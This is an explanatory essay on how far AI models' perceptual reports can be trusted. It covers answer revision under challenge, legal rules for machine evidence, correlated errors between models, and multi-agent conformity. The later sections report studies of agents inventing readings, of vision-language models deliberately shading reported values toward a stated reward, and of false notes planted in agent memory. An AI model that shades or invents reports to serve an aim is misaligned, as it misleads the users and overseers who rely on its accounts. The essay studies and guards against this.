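1. Ask the model about each picture and sort its answers into right and wrong.
2. Challenge every answer in the same words, each time asserting the opposite.
3. Divide the share of wrong answers that the model revises by the share of right answers that it revises.

The test needs many wrong answers, but an accurate model gives few. If the model gets only 20 pictures wrong and revises 12 of those answers, the true revision rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. The user should therefore include many difficult pictures of the kind the model will be given in practice. Each wording of the challenge needs its own test, since "Are you sure?" may not have the same effect as "The answer is no."

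### Neutral questions about details that can be checked

Until someone has measured R for a model, asking it for further details is safer than disputing its answer. If the model reports a cracked windscreen, the insurer can ask where the crack begins and then enlarge that part of the photograph. A blind user whose phone identifies a jar as turmeric can ask what shape the lid is and check by touch. If the model describes the lid wrongly, the user has reason to doubt its reading of the label. A correct description is only weak evidence that the reading is right, because a model can see a lid clearly and still misread small print.

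Such questions don't suggest that the user wants a different answer. They also help reveal the conditions of the observation, since a model that can't identify where the crack begins may not have had a clear view of it. But a follow-up can influence later answers, as it did in the experiments with the director and the blocks, so the user should keep the original answer and ask important questions in new conversations.

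### The same question in a new conversation

Asking the original question again in a new conversation removes the pressure completely, but the model may simply repeat an error.

In the medical study, the researchers asked each first question six times in separate conversations. MedGemma-4B gave the same answer all six times for 98% of the questions, yet about 32% of its answers were wrong, so it must have repeated nearly all of its errors every time. It also gave up almost every right answer when challenged. Neither repetition nor challenge could therefore separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers had set the models to vary their answers very little, and a setting that allowed more variation might have exposed more of the doubtful cases.

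Changing the question without adding pressure can reveal some errors that repeating it misses. The insurer could ask in one conversation whether the windscreen is cracked and in another whether it is intact. If the model says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong.

### Questioning by a second model

A second model can write the follow-up questions. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Cohen and colleagues proposed this for factual claims. One language model makes a claim, and another questions it over several turns, looks for contradictions and then decides whether the claim is true.

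A version for pictures could separate questioning from pressure. The examining model would receive the report and write questions about details that should be visible if the report is correct. Software would put each question to the first model in a new conversation that includes the picture, and the examiner would compare the answers. For the windscreen, the examiner might ask, without mentioning a crack, for a description of the glass in front of the driver. If it instead wrote "The glass is intact", as users did in Islam and colleagues' experiment, a change of answer might show only that the first model gives in easily.

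The examiner should also report which details disagree. If an AI contradicts itself about the colour of the dashboard, that is little reason to doubt its report of the crack, just as a witness who calls a car first blue and then green may still be right about the rest of what they saw.

### Why only a machine can start again

Some children's accuracy recovered when a different adult questioned them. This is the closest human equivalent to starting a new conversation with an AI, but the children could still remember what they had said. Once a witness has backed down in front of the jury, nobody can find out how they would have responded to a gentler question.

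A user can copy a conversation with a model after its first answer and challenge only the copy, leaving the original answer unchanged. Ten more copies can each receive a different challenge, so the user can separate the effect of the challenge's wording from the effect of the picture.

Developers who control the full input can also edit a copy of it so that the model appears to have given the opposite answer, and then challenge that answer too. Suppose the picture shows a cracked windscreen. If the model abandons "cracked" and "intact" equally often, its revisions depend on the challenge and not on the picture. If it abandons "intact" much more often, the picture still influences its answer after a challenge.

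## What courts may rely on when a machine cannot be cross-examined

A court may receive a model's report second-hand, from someone who can't explain it. Suppose a police officer uploads a still from a car-park camera to a chatbot and asks what the man in it is holding. The chatbot answers "a crowbar", and the officer repeats this at trial. The defence can cross-examine the officer, but the officer doesn't know how the chatbot reached its answer.

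### Why the law distrusts second-hand statements

If a bystander had told the officer about the crowbar, the officer's testimony would be hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove what it asserts. American courts exclude hearsay unless one of many exceptions applies. The original speaker may have lied, spoken unclearly, misremembered or misperceived, and jurors can't hear the speaker answer questions about the statement. In *Machine Testimony*, the legal scholar Andrea Roth (2017) gives the example of a robbery victim who tells an officer that he is "damn sure" about a man in a lineup. The victim means about 80% sure, but jurors who hear only the officer may take it to mean 99%.

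The oath, the fear of punishment for perjury and the witness's demeanour mean little for a model. An oath typed into a chatbot's prompt would only add words to its input. Cross-examination assumes that a witness has motives, a moral sense and free will, and Beale and Lawrence write in *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom* that robots have none of these.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence, states that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". That is true of a breath-alcohol machine but not quite of a chatbot, which a lawyer could question in court by typing. Still, jurors might learn little from seeing a chatbot back down, because many models abandon correct answers under pressure.

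### Whether a machine's output is a statement at all

American courts have often treated machine output as physical evidence. In one case that Roth describes, prosecutors had to prove that officers had arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado on the American side of the Mexican border. An officer had entered coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which placed a labelled pin north of the border. A federal appeals court accepted in 2015 that the pin would be "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it. Because software had placed it, the court asked only for proof that the pin was what the prosecution claimed.

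Roth objects that jurors can examine a bloodstained knife for themselves, while the value of the pin depends on whether the software worked. Roth also rejects some defendants' argument that the programmer is the real speaker, because a programmer who designs a machine to report events has not witnessed them. Likewise, no engineer at the chatbot's company has seen the man in the car park. One lawyer's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that AI output is neither testimony nor opinion. But jurors need to know how likely the answer "a crowbar" is to be right, whatever we call it.

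### How machine output misleads, and Roth's safeguards

Roth groups the causes of error into three "black box dangers":

- **Falsehood by design.** Engineers at Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to report misleading figures during pollution tests. A system can also learn to mislead without anyone intending it, as robots in one experiment did when they stopped giving signals that led other robots to food.
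- **Inarticulateness.** If software reports that a man "most likely" died of a heart attack, jurors don't know what probability that means. A correct reading can also mislead, for example when a thermometer stands in front of an air-conditioning duct.
- **Analytical error.** A breath-alcohol machine may confuse acetone with alcohol, and a system that learned from too few examples may find patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

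She does not want courts to exclude evidence from risky machines the way they exclude hearsay. The hearsay rule depends on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, which don't suit machines. Courts also adopted machine evidence partly because people make so many mistakes. The hearsay rule is unpopular even when applied to people, because it shuts out a lot of relevant evidence and many of its exceptions have no empirical support.

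Roth instead wants to give the opposing side ways to test the machine. Before the trial, that side could run the system on different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical cases to an expert. It could also see the system's earlier outputs and, where necessary, its source code. At the trial, it could point out inconsistencies. Judges could warn jurors about machines that people tend to overrate, and require other evidence to support the output of the riskiest ones. Roth also argues that in criminal cases, the constitutional right to confront witnesses should include a right to challenge incriminating machine evidence in these ways. In response to judges who consider this impractical, Welton (2024) proposes rights that depend on the kind of machine.

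Changing a chatbot's input would usually reveal more than reading its code, because its behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers. The defence could give the chatbot the still with the man's hands covered. If it still answered "a crowbar", its original answer would be weak evidence that he was holding one.

Roth also warns that developers often test software under ideal conditions, while parties tend to use it when the evidence is poor. Suppose a model reports a crowbar in 95% of sharp photographs that show one and in 1% of those that don't. For dark stills, the rates are 80% and 10%. If the other evidence puts the chance of a crowbar at 20%, the model's report raises it to 96% when the image is a sharp photograph but only 67% when it is a dark still. A court that heard only the results for sharp photographs would give a report about a dark still far too much weight.

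### Proposed Rule 707

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that an expert's testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable methods reliably. An expert who relies on AI has to meet this standard, but the rule doesn't clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. The committee gives the example of a facial-recognition result from someone who merely "pressed the button".

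Rule 707 would have closed this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces its text. The rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A judge could have admitted such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments.

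The committee published the proposal in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* because AI output often works like expert testimony.

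Opponents of the proposed rule disagreed about what was wrong with it. A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) called it improbable that anyone would offer machine-generated evidence without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the rule would encourage parties to offer such evidence without an expert. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

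In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule but redrafted it. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough. Under the accompanying draft note, judges should consider whether the system has been tested in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced or audited, and whether the opponent has access to it. If nobody can explain how the system works, an expert could still show through testing that it rarely makes mistakes. That option matters for vision-language models, because even their developers can't fully explain a particular answer.

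In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. The committee's parent body sent the rule back for more study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

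Even if it took effect, Rule 707 might not cover a model's report that a man was holding a crowbar. The rule applies only to output that would require an expert if it came from a person, and any bystander can testify to what a man was holding. A model's diagnosis from an X-ray would clearly be covered, but many perceptual reports are about things ordinary witnesses describe every day.

### Bellin's hearsay proposal

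Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would cover the crowbar example. Courts would then exclude such statements unless an exception applied. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them, but Bellin observes in the abstract of his forthcoming article, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), that no evidence rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

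The main objections to Bellin's proposed hearsay rule for AI statements come from works published before his article. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because the rule's remedy is cross-examination, which the committee thinks is impossible with AI. But the rule also covers statements by people who have since died, who cannot be cross-examined either. Roth's objection that a hearsay rule would exclude too much is somewhat persuasive, though Bellin stresses that his proposal would still admit some AI statements.

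The existing exceptions to the hearsay rule rest on assumptions about people, which makes it hard to decide which AI reports to admit. Courts admit a description that someone gives while watching an event, on the theory that the speaker has had no time to forget or to make up a lie. A model's running description of a camera feed would seem to qualify, but an immediate answer doesn't prevent the model from misreading the picture or filling in what usually appears in such scenes, which are more likely than forgetting or lying. Another exception, for hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, would suit AI better because a judge could ask for the model's error rate on similar pictures.

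### The missing prompt and Ontario's draft rules

A New York case shows why courts also need the prompt. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation in a dispute over a trust. According to the committee's agenda book, he could not recall what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. The court entered its own prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time. It found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and did not trust the expert's calculations.

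Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that Ontario's draft rules for civil cases would let a court require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to provide evidence that the system is valid and reliable. If a party hid that AI had generated its evidence, the court would presume the evidence inadmissible.

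Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee that drafted the rules, explains that asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with their colleagues' may give a very different result from asking about the worker's lack of productivity. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, which the law usually protects. The draft therefore leaves disclosure to the judge, who may exclude the evidence if a party keeps the prompt secret. The committee has sent the draft to Ontario's attorney general, and Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026.

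This is a sensible compromise for lawyers' prompts. But the officer in the car-park case has less reason to keep his prompt secret, and the defence has a strong reason to find out whether he asked "What is he holding?" or "Is that a crowbar?"

### A robot's memory and a juror's sympathy

Beale and Lawrence think a robot could be a better witness than a person in one way, because its recording, unlike a human memory, can stay the same until the trial. But the robot's account of that recording could still be wrong. It could keep a perfect video of the car park and describe an umbrella as a crowbar. Beale and Lawrence therefore want courts to examine both the data and the system that produced them.

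Beale and Lawrence also worry that jurors will treat a robot as a person. In one experiment they describe, people rode in a simulated self-driving car that had an unavoidable crash, clearly caused by another driver. Those whose car had a name, a gender and a human voice trusted it more and blamed it less than those whose car drove identically without these features. In another experiment, nearly two-thirds of participants held a robot morally responsible for wrongly withholding $20 from them. Beale and Lawrence acknowledge that jurors may not behave like people in a laboratory, and that human witnesses' looks and voices already sway jurors.

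Jurors may also make the opposite mistake and treat a model as an infallible instrument. Roth warns in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that software may appear more reliable than it is because it seems objective. The committee's draft note suggests telling jurors that evidence isn't reliable just because a machine produced it. Such instructions often make jurors more sceptical without helping them tell reliable evidence from unreliable evidence, so jurors would also need figures on the reliability of the particular system.

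### What each proposal would reveal about one report

Jurors deciding about the crowbar would want the model's error rates on similar stills, the officer's prompt, the original picture and the results of running the model again. The proposals differ in how much of this information jurors would get.

| Proposal | Error rates on similar cases | Prompt | Original input | Chance to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
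| Roth's safeguards | Yes, from testing | In some cases, from the person who entered it | In some cases, from the person who entered it | Yes, with changed inputs |
| Rule 707 as published | Probably, to prove reliability | Not mentioned | Proof that the data were sufficient | Not mentioned |
| Rule 707 as redrafted | Yes, the judge considers them | Not mentioned | The judge considers whether it was sufficient | The judge considers access and reproducibility |
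| Bellin's proposal | Depends on the exception | Depends on the exception | Depends on the exception | Depends on the exception |
| Ontario's draft | If the court requires proof of reliability | If the judge requires it | If the court requires it | Not mentioned |

The original picture is the most useful of these, because jurors can look at it themselves and the defence can test the model on it. Another federal rule generally requires a party to produce the original photograph to prove what it shows. A model's report therefore matters most when the original is lost, there is too much footage to watch, or jurors can't interpret the picture without help.

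A model may repeat the same error on every run, so jurors who saw a rerun would still need to know how often the model errs on labelled pictures of similar quality. A faithful rerun requires the same file, the whole conversation, the settings and the same version of the model, which the company may have withdrawn by the time of the trial. Police who intend to rely on a model's report should therefore save these records and test the model's error rate when they first obtain the report, just as they should record a witness's confidence at the first identification.

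## Comparing several reports and keeping them independent

A fact-finder who doubts one report can look for another. If two reports agree, both become more credible, but only to the extent that one could have been wrong without the other also being wrong.

In 1995 Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the Oklahoma City bombing from a body shop where three employees were working. One of them said with some confidence that McVeigh had come with a second man. The other two did not describe this man at first, but later they remembered him too. The police searched at great expense for an accomplice, but the FBI now believes there wasn't one, and the first witness acknowledged that he may have been thinking of another customer. *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) explains that the employees had discussed their memories before investigators questioned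 them. All three reports of a second man may therefore have come from one employee's memory.

### What a second report adds

Suppose a forest service uses a model to look for smoke in pictures from its watchtowers. Of 1,000 pictures, 100 show smoke. The model flags 80% of the pictures with smoke and 10% of those without, so 80 flags are correct and 90 are false. A flagged picture therefore has a 47% chance of showing smoke.

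The service then asks a second model with the same error rates. Bayes' rule gives the odds of smoke when both say yes:

$$\text{odds after two yes answers} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{H}{F} \times \frac{H'}{F'}$$

H and F are the first model's hit and false-alarm rates. H′ and F′ are the second model's rates on the pictures in which the first model reported smoke. If the models err independently, H′ and F′ are still 80% and 10%. But if the two models tend to mistake the same mist for smoke, F′ is higher.

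| Second model | H′ | F′ | Correct yes answers it confirms | False ones it confirms | Chance of smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 47% |
| Errs independently | 80% | 10% | 64 of 80 | 9 of 90 | 88% |
| Shares many errors | 90% | 50% | 72 of 80 | 45 of 90 | 62% |
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 80 of 80 | 90 of 90 | 47% |

The second yes raises the chance of smoke by 41 percentage points if the errors are independent, but by only about 14 if they are shared.

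Reports can share an error even when no witness has copied another. Two people mistakenly identified Uriah Courtney, and both may have chosen him because he looked like the man whose DNA later matched the evidence. If so, keeping the witnesses apart would not have prevented the error.

### Witnesses who adopt each other's details

Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, measured how readily witnesses adopt details from each other. The two people in each pair watched films of the same crime shot from different angles, so each saw something the other could not. Some pairs discussed the crime before each person took a memory test alone, while others were not allowed to discuss it. Of those who discussed it, 71% reported at least one of two details shown only in their partner's film. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

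The partner had seen those details, so the 71% measures how often witnesses lost their independence, not how often they formed a false belief. But a false detail can spread the same way. In another experiment, the two members of each pair read picture stories that differed only in whether the thief had an accomplice. After talking, most pairs agreed about the accomplice, and they tended to settle on the version of whoever had been more confident at first.

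Some witnesses go along with a partner to avoid an argument, and others decide that the partner had the better view. Witnesses also often mistake details they heard from a partner for details they saw. When participants in one experiment marked which details they had only heard about, they wrongly attributed about half of those details to the slides they had seen. Such mistakes limit what a warning can do. In a study that warned people a week after the discussion, 28% still reported at least one false detail, compared with 32% of those who weren't warned. In another study, a warning in the same session as the discussion worked much better, though it did not eliminate the partner's influence.

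Witnesses also commonly talk to each other. In an Australian survey of students who had witnessed a crime with other people present, 86% had discussed it with another witness. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003, the witnesses waited together in a small room, where one mentioned a camouflage jacket. Several then described the jacket to the police, who included it in a national alert, but surveillance footage showed the killer in a grey hooded sweatshirt.

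*Witness separation* (2020), a College of Policing guideline for British police, says officers should take first accounts from witnesses separately and out of earshot of one another. In 14 of the 16 studies behind the guideline, contact with other witnesses made people significantly more likely to report things they had not seen. Most participants were students in laboratories, and the College rates the evidence as moderate.

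Discussion between witnesses can also help. *Recounting a Common Experience* describes experiments in which pairs of witnesses interviewed together gave more accurate testimony, apparently because partners removed each other's errors. Police can get independent accounts and still benefit from discussion if they record each account before the witnesses talk. Some British forces give witnesses a booklet of questions to complete at the scene. In one test, people who used it reported 42% more correct details than people who were simply asked what they had seen. The review by Gabbert and colleagues cites evidence that the booklet also helps witnesses resist false details later.

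### Asking one model again

The easiest way to get a second report is to ask the same model the same question again. Comparing the two answers can expose an error that the model makes only sometimes.

Leading models do make such errors on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Random errors alone would cause some of this drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

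Each group began with a question that at least one of five leading models had failed in four tries, so the models would probably do better on easy questions in general. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. None of the five best models failed any group on every try, so asking again would have exposed many of their errors.

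Other errors are stable. MedGemma repeated nearly all of its mistakes about medical scans, and models can also answer consistently when they have been misled. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models five times on problems from a graduate economics exam. Adding a red herring cut accuracy from 55% to 44%, but consistency barely changed, going from 0.86 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the same answer all five times. Someone who used agreement as a measure of confidence would therefore have missed the drop in accuracy.

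Rewording a question can expose some stable errors. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded school mathematics problems. For the median model, 18% of the answers that were right at first became wrong under at least one new wording, and 64% of those that were wrong at first became right under at least one. If a model with those rates answers 940 of 1,000 problems correctly, rewording would change about 169 of its right answers and at least 38 of its 60 wrong ones. At least 18% of the changed answers would have been wrong at first, compared with at most 3% of the unchanged ones. A changed answer is therefore worth checking, though most would have been right at first. The test used text, so the rates may differ for pictures.

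### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model may avoid the first one's stable errors, but developers train their models on similar data, so the two may share some errors. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 17,056 questions about photographs. When at least one model in a pair got a question wrong, both got it wrong 32% to 37% of the time. If the two models made the same number of errors, each failed on about half of the questions that the other failed on. The smoke detector example assumed a similar overlap.

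When two of the models both failed, GPT-5 judged that they had failed in the same general way 71% to 76% of the time, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions without pictures, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some of this overlap may come from flaws in the tests. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all 12 of its models missed, and some of the questions look defective. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, and in another the option marked correct is garbled. When the answer key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer appear to share a mistake.

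The overlap also varies greatly between pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers from two models to difficult science questions. Across four pairs, both answers were wrong in the same way in 2% to 47% of the comparisons where at least one was wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer or basic design. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so the two best models may not make the best pair. For vision-language models, *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports high error correlations between models of the same design and low ones between models of different designs.

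Voting doesn't remove errors that models share. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 vision-language models voted on questions about photographs. The vote was right 86.7% of the time and the best single model 86.3%, although picking the right model for each question would have given 95.1%. On 2.5% of the questions, the majority outvoted a correct answer from the best model. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL, and tended to be wrong together. On Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best model's 90.5%. Weak models lowered the score, but 15 reasonably accurate models with independent errors would have scored far above 84%.

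Models may make the same mistakes partly because they guess alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of a category, such as a tree. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's first answers. Across 14 categories, the most popular answer made up 75% of the models' answers on average and 34% of people's. If a blurred picture leaves a detail open, several models may therefore fill it in with the same typical object, while several people would choose different ones. Extending this result from words to pictures is a guess, but *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows cases in which three separately trained vision-language models ignored the picture and confidently gave the same wrong answer. Those cases were selected, so they don't show how common the problem is.

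People who judge separately seem to share fewer errors than different AI models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

The forest service can measure the overlap on pictures its staff have labelled. It collects the first model's false reports of smoke and counts how many the second model repeats, then does the same with the correct reports. The service can use these counts to calculate F′ and H′, and may find that a weaker second model is more useful. Suppose another model detects only 70% of smoke and raises false alarms on 15% of clear pictures, but errs independently of the first. It would confirm 56 of the 80 correct reports and about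 13 or 14 of the 90 false ones. If both models reported smoke, the chance of smoke would then be 81%, compared with 62% when the second model is more accurate but shares the first one's errors.

When two models examine the same hazy picture, the haze can mislead both. A picture of the same hillside from another tower might add more than a second model would, because mist that looks like smoke from one side may not look like it from the other.

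### Models that read each other's answers

Software often lets several models discuss a question before one of them reports, which puts them in the same position as the employees in the body shop. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such discussion on 13 models, using 4,838 multiple-choice questions about facts, not images. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading messages from other agents that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer.

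In the most elaborate version, one agent introduced the false answer, one invented supporting details, one claimed that everybody agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in. GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% to 41.6%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 20.5% to 45.9%. These are older models, and a group in which every other member promotes the same falsehood is much worse than an ordinary team. The experiment therefore shows how much agreement can mislead a model, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

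Adding more agents did not always increase their influence. When the other agents had no special roles, their influence grew until there were about seven and then levelled off. With assigned roles, it peaked at six. In groups of nine or more, models made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues think such a well-coordinated group looked suspicious, though they did not test this separately.

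GPT-4o gave up 46% of its right answers under pressure from a group without roles, but only 18% when it was told to settle on its own answer first and to justify any departure from it. This instruction works somewhat like the booklet for witnesses. It protects less well than keeping the models apart, because the model can see the other agents' messages while it forms its own view.

Training a model to resist its peers can also make it reject correct answers. After Xu and colleagues trained a small Llama model only on examples of resisting false accounts, it gave up 38.5% of its right answers when the other agents gave the correct answer. Adding examples in which the others were right reduced that share to about 1%, and the model still resisted most false accounts.

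A false claim can also seem to be confirmed when agents that accepted it repeat it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built networks of agents that exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a shared collection of web pages. Some agents promoted one of 540 invented claims. Any other agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the rest could find. In the worst case, 96% of the ordinary agents accepted the claim. Acceptance barely fell after the promoters stopped, because their articles and the agents' notes remained. At best, corrections aimed at the particular claim reduced acceptance from 84% to 28%.

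An agent in such a network could find ten articles that all go back to one source, and together they would be no stronger evidence than that source alone. The forest service can avoid this by giving each model the picture in its own conversation and saving every answer before any model sees another's. If the models then discuss a disagreement, the service can still count how many reported smoke independently.

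### Faded memories and lost context

Separate reports stay independent only if the record of them survives, and a human witness's record degrades over time. Studies cited in *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) suggest that people can freely recall only 10% to 25% of a day's details after one night, and that they lose exact details before the general sense. They also forget where they learned something before they forget the thing itself, so after a few weeks a witness may still describe the camouflage jacket but no longer remember that somebody else mentioned it.

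A picture in a model's input does not fade, but a model can process only so much input at once, so in long sessions the software may remove the picture or replace it with a summary or notes. Removing the picture loses its information abruptly, while notes keep much more of it but also keep the model's mistakes.

Zou's experiment measured both effects with Claude Opus 5.5. An agent went through ten simulated days of conversation, each with about as many words as an American reads or hears in a day. Every night it used the day's transcript to rewrite its notes, within a size limit. At the end it answered questions from the notes alone and got 76% right. When the memory kept only the most recent messages that fit, the agent got 14% right.

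In other runs, Zou altered the transcript before the agent wrote its notes. Changing details in 40% of the messages to plausible wrong ones lowered the score from 76% to 60%, because the agent recorded the wrong details as facts. Inserting passages and words from *Moby-Dick* into 40% of the messages had no measurable effect. The agent recognised the inserted text and left it out, and in one run it marked 112 pieces of text as corrupted in its notes. In a run with plausible false details, it marked one.

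The agent was often misled even when the transcript also contained the truth. When at least one correct copy of the answer remained alongside an altered one, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 75% when Zou altered nothing. Both versions were plausible, so the agent may have had no way to tell which was true, but it could have noted the conflict. The experiment used only one model and three conversation histories, and it tested text instead of pictures. False notes don't always change an agent's answers. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, Sakib and Das (2026) planted false notes in the memories of four models, and 82 of 1,064 quiz answers changed, with the highest rates in a small open model.

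A model that misreads an image usually reports something that could have been there. If the forest service's model mistakes mist for smoke and writes "smoke on the north ridge, 14:10", nothing in the note looks wrong. If a second model reads only the note and agrees, it adds no evidence that there was smoke. Ten later summaries that mention the smoke all depend on the first model's reading of the image.

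The service should therefore keep the original picture, the question and the first answer, and link every note to the picture it describes. When a decision depends on the note, staff or a second model should look at the picture without reading the note first. If the picture is gone, the earliest answer is the best remaining evidence, and later notes based on it don't count as further reports.

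## Agents' accounts of what they saw and did

Eyewitness research mostly assumes that witnesses are trying to tell the truth but may be mistaken. That assumption is less safe for a model that a developer has trained, or a company has instructed, to reach a goal, because an accurate report can make the goal harder to reach. The problem matters most with agents, models that carry out tasks by opening files, running programs and using websites. An agent usually finishes with a report of what it saw and did, which is all that many users read.

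### Error, invention and misreporting that serves an aim

Suppose a water company has an agent read photographs of 2,000 pressure gauges and report any above 6 bar. One gauge shows 8 bar, but the agent reports 5. It may have misread a blurred dial, which is an error. It may have written 5 without opening the photograph, because most of the gauges show about 5. That is inventing a reading to fill a gap, like the descriptions of absent images. Or it may have read 8 and reported 5 because its instructions reward it for raising few alarms, which is misreporting to serve an aim.

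The company gets the same false number in each case but needs a different remedy. A sharper photograph would help with misreading, and a record of which files the agent opened would expose an invented number. Neither would reveal a shaded reading, which the company could detect only by comparing it with the photograph or with a reading made without the reward. An agent can shade a reading without intending to deceive if the reward or instruction pushes its reports in a particular direction.

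### How well people spot lies

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether others were lying. The judges were right about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but 47% of lies. If half of all statements were lies, a judgement that someone was lying would be correct 55% of the time.

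Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, concluded that people miss lies mainly because there are few good signs to find, and less because they look for the wrong ones. Liars behave much like people telling the truth, so training jurors to read faces would not help much.

The content of a statement is more useful. In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (2014), Nahari, Vrij and Fisher found that truthful accounts contained more details that an investigator could check. In *The Use-the-Best Heuristic Facilitates Deception Detection* (2023), Verschuere and colleagues found that people who judged intuitively did no better than chance, while people told to consider only how detailed a statement was could tell lies from truths. Detail can help separate liars from honest witnesses, though it is a poor guide to whether an honest witness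 is right.

These signs probably don't apply to models. A liar has to work to invent details and risks being caught, but a model can produce a file name or a line number as easily as any other text. The user therefore has to check such details instead of counting them.

### Advisors that shade a reading when it pays

Hasani Balyani (2026), in *Read, Then Shade?*, tested whether a stated reward changes what vision-language models report. Each picture showed a red circle above a line numbered from 0 to 20. The model had to report the circle's position to a client who could not see the picture and would move to the reported number. According to the prompt, the model would receive the highest simulated reward if the client ended up three units to a specified side of the circle. For example, if the circle was at 9 and the specified side was the right, the model would receive the highest reward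 for reporting 12.

The model received every scene as an image, as a sentence giving the circle's true position, and as both together. In a separate conversation that didn't mention payment, Hasani Balyani asked where the circle was, to check that the model could read the picture. The table covers 120 scenes per model.

| Model | Read the picture correctly when asked neutrally | Shaded by exactly three units: text | Text and image | Image |
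|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63% | 16% | 18% | 5% |
| InternVL3 2B | 68% | 100% | 100% | 23% |

Both Qwen models also reported the true position every time when the truth earned the highest reward, so poor vision doesn't explain their slanted reports. Gemma often misread the pictures, so it is hard to tell whether its wrong reports were slanted or just mistaken.

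The study's pooled difference of 0.14 compares text with images. Across the first three models, 72% of text reports and 58% of image reports were off by exactly the paid amount. The difference doesn't measure how much the models shaded their reports overall, and it depends heavily on which models are included. Adding InternVL3, which Hasani Balyani tested later, would raise it to about 0.30.

The lower rate for images is not a sign of greater honesty. Of the 33 image reports in which Qwen2.5-VL 3B missed the paid number, 20 were true and 13 were wrong in some other way. When the model had to write down its reading before its report, it read all 120 pictures correctly but then shaded 117 of the reports. A client would notice the discrepancy only if they saw both numbers. Three of the four models still shaded every text report when told that the client wanted the true position.

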